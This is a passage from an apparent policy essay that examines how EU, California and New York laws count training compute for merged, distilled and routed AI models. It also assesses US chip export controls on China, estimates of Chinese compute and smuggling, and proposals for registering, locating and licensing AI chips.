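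Restricting research is the only remedy here that directly affects g. Barnett suggests that governments could track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a state that recruited many of them into a secret programme might attract notice. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres is unlikely to open its classified research to them.

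Barnett wants such restrictions to target research that makes AI more capable in general, to preserve as much of the benefit from other AI as possible. If Patel and Han are right about data, that research would be hard to separate from other work, because much of the gain they measured came from collecting and filtering text better, which is also ordinary work for search engines, libraries and companies building harmless models. They also note that automated researchers could do much of this work by testing different datasets. If AI systems take over a large share of AI research, a government could no longer learn how fast the compute requirement was falling by interviewing human researchers.

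## How laws count compute when a model is built from parts

A regulator who picks the right threshold still has to decide which computation counts towards it. That decision matters little for a model trained in one run, but it can change the total by a large factor for a model built from parts. The European rules add up the compute behind merged models but probably not the compute behind models that stay separate. California's law contains far less detail about parts.

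### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act describes cumulative compute only in general terms, in one of the explanatory recitals that precede its articles. The details are in an annex to the European Commission's guidelines. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any that directly updates its parameters. The annex then deals with particular techniques:

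| Counted | Left out |
|---|---|
| Training of models whose weights the developer merges or averages | Training of the teacher model in distillation |
| Training of an existing model whose weights serve as a starting point | Training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers |
| Generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible |

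The Commission describes the items it leaves out as examples and says the list may change as technology develops.

Summaries of the guidelines can be unreliable, even about their date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion as the 2025 text, so its dates are probably wrong. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments lists no change to how developers count compute.

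### Four models merged, combined or kept apart

Suppose a company trains four models independently, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP for each. None of them reaches half the European threshold. If the company merges their weights into one model, it has to add up the compute:

4 × (4 × 10^24) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The merged model is over the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission. Because merging usually works much worse than joint training, the company could argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the company and expects evidence such as benchmark results.

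The total is lower if the four models began as copies of one seed. If the seed took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and each copy then received another 1 × 10^24, the company used 7 × 10^24 in total, which is below the threshold. The guidelines don't explicitly say that developers should count the seed once, but Erben and colleagues recommend it. Counting the seed four times would include computation that never happened.

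The annex doesn't mention separate models behind a router, so whether to add up their compute is a matter of interpretation. The argument against adding it up is that the annex refers to combining or integrating weights, and a router that only chooses between models doesn't change their weights. The AI Act also distinguishes models from the systems that contain them, and applies its rules on general-purpose models to each model inside a system. On this reading, the company has four models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, each subject to the ordinary rules for general-purpose models and none presumed to pose systemic risk.

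The argument for adding up the four models' compute relies on the general rule about counting all compute that contributes to capabilities, and on the Commission's statement that it understands "model" in a broad sense. But the Commission makes that statement while explaining that successive stages of development belong to one model, and applying it to four models that share no training would be a stretch. Counting each model separately is therefore the more likely reading, unless the company goes on to train the router and the four models together as a mixture of experts. The annex covers that case, because the company would be using existing weights as a starting point.

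When a developer builds a mixture of experts from existing models, Erben and colleagues would instead count only the compute of the largest one. The table compares the two approaches, leaving out any training after the models are joined.

| What the company does with the four models | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Merges their weights | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
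| Builds a mixture of experts from them | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Keeps them separate behind a router | probably 4 × 10^24 FLOP each | 4 × 10^24 FLOP each |

The Commission's treatment of the mixture of experts is safer for a regulator than Erben and colleagues' rule, which would ignore three quarters of the compute in this example. That matters because building a mixture and then training it jointly has given some of the best results of any way of joining separate experts. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They chose the rule because it is practical, and say regulators may need to reconsider it if developers start doing this.

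### How a teacher's compute drops out of the count

The rule on distillation exempts the compute used to train the teacher model, but not always the compute used to run it. If the teacher generates training text that stays private, the developer has to count the compute used to generate it.

Generating a student model's training text can take far more compute than training the student. For example, a teacher with 1 trillion parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP, might generate 1 trillion tokens to train a student with 8 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter for each token, training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40 times as much.

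In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If the developer of this student model also kept only a tenth of the teacher's output, the teacher would have to generate 10 trillion tokens.

| Source of the student's training text | Student's cumulative compute |
|---|---|
| Private; the developer keeps everything the teacher writes | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
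| Private; the developer keeps the best tenth | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Publicly accessible | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

The same small student could therefore be at twice the European threshold or at less than a hundredth of it. None of the three totals includes the teacher's own 10^26 FLOP. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text, which is a sensible reason when they collect text from the internet. The annex doesn't say whether the exemption applies when a developer publishes its own synthetic data and then trains on it. A literal reading would exempt that data, although publishing it would also give it to competitors.

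Counting the teacher's training in full would also be a problem, because every student of this teacher would start at ten times the threshold, even models small enough to run on a phone. Erben and colleagues also point out that nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's compute contributes to the student's abilities.

### When several companies build one model

The European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model, so the company can't restart the compute count by releasing a new version. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24, its total passes the 10^25 threshold and it has to notify the Commission.

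If a second company does the additional training, a different test applies. The Commission normally regards a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Here a third is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the second company used 2 × 10^24. The first company released a model below the threshold, and the second isn't a provider. It appears that nobody has to notify the Commission about the finished model, even though its total training compute is the same as before.

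The second company would become a provider if it didn't know how much compute went into the original model and couldn't estimate it. For an original that isn't classed as posing systemic risk, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP instead, about 90 times lower than the figure in this example.

Merging other companies' models is even harder to classify. Someone who averages the weights of four open models uses hardly any compute, but the resulting model has a large cumulative compute total. The guidelines don't specify whether the "training compute used for the modification" includes what the other developers used to train the models being added. If that compute doesn't count, someone could create a merged model whose cumulative total exceeds the threshold without becoming a provider.

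The one-third test protects many small businesses that adapt models for their own use, and the Commission says few modifications currently meet it. It becomes a weakness only if many companies each add a modest amount of compute to the same line of models. If the original model is already classified as posing systemic risk, a company whose modification meets the test takes on the stricter duties, however small its own compute total is.

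### A default rule and its incentives

The Commission could not list every technique in advance, and neither could Erben and colleagues. They propose including compute by default if the answer to either of two questions is yes:

1. Does the computation directly update the parameters of the final model?
2. Does it create training inputs that depend on the current state of that model?

The Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero shows why the second question is necessary. Choosing a move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used for self-play because the games depended on the system's current ability.

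By the same logic, they would leave out synthetic text that could train any model, since its value doesn't depend on the student. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the recital in the AI Act, which names synthetic data generation. Under their rule, the 8-billion-parameter student would count for 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP whether its text was public or private. That is simpler to calculate, but it would remove the one part of the European rules that takes a powerful teacher into account.

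They also suggest that developers needn't track techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks. This saves work, but some techniques that use little compute change a model substantially. For the language model Tülu 405B, one stage of training on human-style preferences took around 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of its total training compute. The model's average score was 58.2 after fine-tuning alone and 61.2 after this stage.

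Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that comply on paper but defeat the purpose of counting compute. The European rules already do this. They discourage merging because they count all the compute behind a merged model, but they leave out most of the compute behind a distilled one, even though distillation is a much more effective way to get a capable small model. A company close to the threshold would also have a reason to keep its models separate, even if joining them would make a better product.

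### The wording in California and New York

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. New York's wording is similar. This approach works well for a model that one company trains and then improves in stages.

California's definition works less well for the merged model. The state's threshold is ten times the European one, so the equivalent example is four models of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. One could argue that all four runs trained the merged model, which puts the total at 1.6 × 10^26, over the threshold. But the statute refers to "the original training run" in the singular, and merging adds almost no compute, so on a narrower reading the total stays at 4 × 10^25, below the threshold. The definition doesn't mention merging,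 synthetic data or distillation, so a court would have to choose between these readings.

Unlike the European wording, the American wording includes integer operations. If developers moved much of their training to integer arithmetic, the European threshold, read literally, would not count that part of the training.

### Closing the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques that can improve a model while keeping its training compute low: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using unusually heavy inference compute. The European guidelines already cover much of the first three, since they count a developer's own fine-tuning and the training behind any weights it reuses. Lawmakers could close most of the remaining gaps with clearer wording:

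- For reused weights, the law could count all the compute behind them, whoever paid for it, and count any shared stage once. The company that releases the result would have to notify the regulator.
- For distillation, developers could name the teacher and test the student for the teacher's dangerous abilities. This avoids assigning a share of the teacher's compute to each student.
- For models behind a router, a company could notify the regulator when the models in one product exceed the threshold together. The regulator could then ask for tests of the whole product.

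The last rule would cover many harmless services that switch between a cheap model and an expensive one, so notification should probably be the only automatic duty. The rule would also miss a customer who connects models from several companies. Redefining training compute wouldn't help with heavy inference, which happens after the developer has finished counting.

### Designating a model below the threshold

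The AI Act lets the European Commission designate models that the compute count misses. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this power applies to models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The provider has to comply from the moment it learns of the decision, and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

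So a company can't escape the strictest duties just by arranging its training to keep total compute low. If the four models were combined into something as capable as the best single models, the Commission could designate the result regardless of its FLOP count. Separate models behind a router are a harder case, because the power to designate applies to models, and perhaps none of the four would be dangerous alone.

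The Commission also has to find out about the model. Under the Act, a model with capabilities at the level of the most advanced ones counts as posing systemic risk even without a designation. But under the Commission's guidelines, only the compute rules currently trigger a duty to notify. Providers of free, open-source models below the threshold don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, and merged models are usually made from open ones.

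Better capability tests would help, but they may take a while. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and ranked criteria for systemic risk lower. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

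The standard for designation also rises as the most advanced models improve, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time. A model assembled from parts that reproduced a dangerous ability from two years earlier might fall far short of that standard. Designation is therefore most useful against a developer who reaches the frontier with an unusually low FLOP count, and much less useful against the many who could catch up later.

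## Whether chip export controls limit what their targets can train

Legal thresholds let developers train models of any size, provided they report and test them. Since October 2022, the United States has taken a harsher approach to Chinese developers by trying to keep advanced AI chips from them. This is the largest attempt so far to deny anyone compute. China has a small share of the world's AI chips, partly because of these controls, but enough chips reach Chinese companies, legally or illegally, to train models above every threshold in current law. One estimate puts the best Chinese models about half a year behind American ones, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the controls work.

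### From chip sales to rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). It also covered chipmaking equipment and restricted the help Americans could give such projects anywhere in the world (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023).

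The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia could sell China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with performance density, which relates a chip's processing power to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the new rules also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been getting restricted goods through other places.

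President Trump relaxed the controls on 8 December 2025 by announcing that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A rule followed on 13 January 2026. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case if the parties met security requirements. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, had warned that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia could sell to China only under licence and in limited numbers. The relaxation seems to have had little effect on sales inside China. In November 2026, Singh wrote in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Nvidia had lost the domestic Chinese market.

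Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries without clearly breaking the rules. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity isn't exporting anything to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A new rule changed this. BIS announced it in a statement dated 15 November, and it took effect when it was published on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, according to the BIS statement (2026).

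Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more computing power than about 760 H100 chips provide. The official limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units.

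That cluster is small by industry standards, but at 35% utilisation its 760 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in just under five months and reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 14 months. They would need 12 years to reach 10^26. BIS adds together data centres that share computing resources and workloads, a provision that matters more as low-communication training improves. Morrison Foerster's lawyers consider the details of this provision unsettled enough to urge companies to comment on it before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

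The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips installed years ago if their owner starts using them to serve such customers.

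### How many chips Chinese companies can use

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15% (Tao 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). Converting China's share into a number of chips involves a lot of guesswork. In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk tried two methods in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* One added up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad, for a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

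The next day ChinaTalk published an independent estimate by a second author, who started from demand. He calculated that Chinese AI services and training runs use at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. He then assumed that only a fifth of all installed chips are in use at any moment, which also gives a total of 2.8 million. The match depends on that assumption. He considered any share from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

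Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million for 2026, according to ServerNews' Russian trade report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates with a new model that rented chips equal roughly 1.2 million H100s and make up a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of about 6 million.

| Estimate | For | Total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad |
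|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, first model | April 2026 | 2.8 million | more than a third |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | about 6 million | 1.2 million |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | end of 2027 | 8.8 million | 2.8 million |

Singh reports that the Institute for Progress also expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The institute made that forecast before the November rule. ChinaTalk's estimate of the share fell from over a third to a fifth because its author changed the model, so the drop isn't evidence that Chinese companies rented less.

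Chinese factories supply much less computing power than these totals might suggest. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that the Institute for Progress expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million from the United States. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so Huawei's output would equal roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100s, well under half of what Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates, according to ServerNews, that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships. It identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck.

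Huawei may be catching up faster in the quality of individual chips than in the quantity it can make. The Institute for Progress expected it to have no chip that matched the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. In autumn 2026, Huawei said that its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. However, the chip may not be in mass production by then, and a better design would not relieve the shortage of memory.

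### Diverted chips and doubtful enforcement

Smuggling has probably supplied China with more computing power than Huawei will in 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US controls through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's compute at the time. Court records and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China had acquired legally or made itself. If that ratio is right, smuggled chips made up between a fifth and more than half of China's total compute, depending on how much went undetected.

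Even the lowest estimate is large compared with what a single training run needs. About 37,000 H100s running for three months at 35% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. Diverted chips alone could supply nearly eight such clusters if their owners pooled them. The chips probably have many owners, so the controls may limit the size of Chinese training runs more than one would expect from the total number of chips. But the controls don't keep Chinese developers below any existing legal threshold. Enforcing the cap of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would be harder still, since about 90 H100s could reach it in a year.

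Rented chips matter especially because they sit in bigger clusters than most domestic chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. About 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, southern Malaysia, so a regulator would have few sites to check.

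Several people allege that Chinese laboratories have trained leading models on chips the United States bars from export to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a November 2026 social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports accusations that Moonshot used restricted chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called those accusations entirely unfounded. Even if DePue is right, the chips were not necessarily smuggled, because a company could have rented them abroad while the law on renting was unclear. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call the new rule's position on whether such past rentals were legal "contestable".

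How much the rule reduces China's compute depends on whether BIS enforces it. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, and the rule gives no criteria for deciding them. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest content. That exemption could be very large, because DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. The rule also doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

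Politics adds to the doubt about whether the controls limit what their targets can train. According to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The Singapore company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk writes that US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and that a week after the rule Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang.

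Companies have nevertheless begun to change their plans. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns, and the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese customers. On 19 November, the US House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for licences for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The two companies needed licences because the US has since 2023 applied its licence requirement to companies with Chinese parents wherever they operate (Tolomia, 2026).

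ChinaTalk's model gives a rough estimate of how much later China's compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips would reach a given level if the rule were enforced. Each tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so the headline figure of six months would require stopping roughly half of it. Six months may be worth a lot to a government that wants to stay ahead, but it only postpones the problem for supporters of a compute cap, who want to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model.

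### Why a short lag doesn't settle the matter

Chinese models are close behind American ones on most public measures. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about 6.5 months, according to Heffernan. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, this 39-point gap means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Heffernan describes the gap as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary.

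Preferences in everyday chat may also understate how much models differ on difficult work. A joint American and British assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed significantly worse than the latest American models on cyber tasks.

It is tempting to conclude from a lag of six months that denying chips hardly matters. But a lag measured in months will look short even when the difference in compute is enormous, because the whole field moves so fast. Suppose one country's largest training runs use r times as much compute as another's, and both use equally good methods. If training compute grows by a factor of G each year and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of g, the second country's lag in years is

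lag = ln r / ln(G × g)

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. If training runs grow fivefold a year and algorithmic progress continues at its historical rate of threefold a year, China lags by 12 months. The Institute calculated a similar lag, 13 months, from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the lag to about 10 months at sixfold a year and 8.5 months at tenfold.

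By the same formula, doubling the gap in compute adds only about three months to the lag. So if the controls had halved the compute available for China's best training runs, a chart of model releases would show almost no effect.

The observed lag of 6.5 months is half of what the Institute would expect given its estimate that Chinese developers have a sixteenth of American training compute. It is the lag the Institute would expect if they had a quarter. The Institute attributes the shorter lag to Chinese laboratories' distillation of American models. China has rejected American accusations of aggressive and malicious distillation. The calculation can't confirm the Institute's explanation, because the lag would also be shorter than expected if Chinese developers had better methods, or more chips, than the Institute assumed.

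If distillation does explain the short lag, Chinese developers depend on having a stronger American model to learn from, so they could stay close behind indefinitely and still be unable to take the lead. If they trained their models on rented or smuggled Blackwells, the short lag is evidence that they obtained advanced chips despite the controls, not that chips don't matter.

The lag and benchmark scores also don't measure how the controls affect a country's ability to run its models after training. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that when Kimi K3 brought in new users, Moonshot neared its server limit and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity. This is evidence of a shortage of chips for running a model, though popular American services can run out of capacity too. A country with good models but few chips can do less with them, especially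 as companies put more of their computing into agents that work for hours.

The companies most vocal about the controls have money at stake. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues in *2028* (2026) that access to chips is the most important ingredient in developing AI. Huang, whose company wants to sell those chips, claimed in 2025 that China was "right behind us". In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but major bottlenecks remained.

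### A comparison that would show the effect

To measure the controls' effect, researchers would have to compare China's progress with what it would have been without them. They can't use American compute as the baseline, because American companies also have more money. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major companies. With those budgets, Chinese companies would have far fewer chips than American ones even without the controls.

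If everyone paid the same price for computing, this difference in spending would produce a gap of about 7.5 times, and the controls would account for only about a factor of two in the 16-fold gap. This estimate is crude because it compares a single year's spending with training compute. It also assumes that the controls don't affect China's budgets, although companies can't spend money on chips that nobody may sell them. ByteDance and Alibaba's applications for 1.12 million H200s suggest that they would have bought many more if they could. Under the formula above, a factor of two corresponds to about three months of lag, and the lag due to the controls would be longer if they also reduced budgets.

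The November rule offers a better test because it affects some Chinese companies much more than others. Researchers could divide the companies into two groups by how much of their computing they rented in Southeast Asia before the rule, and follow both groups for two years. If renting mattered, the companies that relied on it should fall behind the others in the size of their training runs and release their models later. They might also raise prices or limit usage. Researchers would have to measure how many chips the companies actually lost, since there may be no shortage to study if BIS doesn't enforce the rule.

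They would also need to separate models trained with heavy distillation from the rest, although outsiders often can't tell which those are. And companies may respond to the rule by spending more on chips from Huawei. Singh reports that DeepSeek already plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, in a project due in 2027. A strong V5 would show that domestic chips can support advanced training, but not that Huawei can make enough of them for all of DeepSeek's competitors.

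### Whether scarcity produced sparse models

A common argument is that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese companies to become more efficient. The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model that matched dense models trained with much more compute. If a shortage of chips led to that design, export controls sped up the kind of progress that weakens fixed compute thresholds.

The timing is at least consistent with this. In 2024 Meta, which had plenty of chips, was still training a large dense model, Llama 3.1 405B. Zenobia Chan argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that the controls gave Chinese companies stronger reasons to improve efficiency and adapt models to weaker chips. But she adds that American companies pursue efficiency too, and calls the difference between the two countries a matter of degree.

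Companies with plenty of chips also build sparse models. Meta's researchers assembled mixtures of experts in the same year with Branch-Train-MiX, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models also use the design. It saves money on training a model and on serving one to millions of people, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to adopt it even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency to limited capital and the government's priorities as well as limited access to large-scale compute.

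The H800's specifications also fit the argument badly. The 2022 rule restricted fast links between chips, so the H800 had slower links than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. A mixture of experts needs less arithmetic than a dense model but more communication, so a developer constrained only by slow links would have had a reason to prefer a dense model. DeepSeek's custom communication software looks much more like a response to the controls than its sparse design does. The sparse design could still be a response to having too few chips overall, but the number of chips DeepSeek had depended on its budget as well as on the controls.

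The claim that export controls caused DeepSeek's sparse design rests mainly on the fact that the design came after the controls. Internal evidence would be more convincing, such as early experiments showing that DeepSeek's engineers preferred a dense design until they ran short of chips. Outsiders could check whether Chinese developers with fewer chips build sparser models than those with more, after accounting for budget and model size.

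Even if the claim were true, the effect on the American lead would be limited. DeepSeek published its methods, so a company with 16 times as much compute can use them too, and if they work equally well at that scale, the gap between that company and DeepSeek stays the same. Published methods do weaken a fixed compute threshold, because they let every developer do more while staying below it.

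## Whether tracking chips can cover what thresholds miss

Export controls try to keep chips away from certain buyers. A government could instead let companies own chips but track where the chips are and what they compute. Supporters of compute controls can offer tracking as an answer to the argument about modular AI, because ten separately trained experts need chips just as one large model does. Tracking works well for new chips in large data centres whose owners cooperate, but badly for small undeclared clusters, which matter more each year as algorithms improve.

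### Why a count of chips ignores how a model is divided

A company that runs 10,000 H100s for a year at 35% utilisation gets about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It could use this to train one model above the American thresholds, or 20 experts with about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, all below the European one. A rule that applies to single models may miss the experts. A regulator who counts chips and running hours gets the same total in both cases, though that total also includes any computing used for inference.

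A count of chips works the same way for any model architecture because it measures only the amount of computation. But a company that spent the year on weather forecasts could have the same total as one that trained AI models, so the regulator still has to find out what the chips were doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the owner accounts for every workload and any idle time, and the figures have to add up to everything the data centre could have computed. The regulator needs independent evidence for each entry. Otherwise, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out, a developer could claim to use 20% of a data centre for training while using all of it for one large run.

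Koopmanschap and Barten think strict monitoring could stop violations at known sites and bring new chips into those sites, with a complete shutdown or a halt to chip production as the last resort. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or political obstacles.

### Registries and customer checks

A chip registry records each chip's identity, owner and location. Officials would follow a new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. Only a few factories would have to take part. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry.

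Records for chips already sold are incomplete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, the building it is in may not be. Epoch AI has located sites that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

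Cloud companies can check their customers much as banks do, by asking who owns the business and what it wants the chips for. They can also add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Ansari rates these checks and several related ways to monitor chips:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
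| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now | Miss privately owned chips and don't combine data from different providers |
| Software that recognises AI training from usage patterns | Deployable now with cooperative providers; near term against evasion | Nobody has tested it systematically on disguised workloads |
| Customer identity checks | Near term | Customers can divide their work among providers |
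| Power monitoring | Deployable now for finding large sites; near term for recognising AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

"Near term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. The recognition software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but it is less accurate when a customer spreads training over several providers.

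### Location checks, licences and inspections

A location check relies on the limited speed of signals. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. Petrie and colleagues say the result is typically precise only to the country level. They also propose protecting the key physically, since anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

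A time-limited licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to keep working. When it expires, the chip stops, or performs only a few basic tasks, until the regulator issues a new one. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable remote off switch, because an owner could block a command to stop. Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers might be able to add licences to existing chips by changing the firmware, the built-in code that controls a device. An attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat such protection by disturbing the voltage as the chip checks a signature.

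Inspectors can compare the chips in a building with the registry, and whistleblowers can tell them which buildings to visit. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would also protect them from dismissal and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill then went to the House of Representatives.

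### What Nvidia and Congress are doing

Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip is in from signal delay. Customers install the software, called Fleet Intelligence, on their servers. It supports three generations of chips, but only the two newest can prove cryptographically that they are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling because customers could originally decline to install it and it can't switch a chip off.

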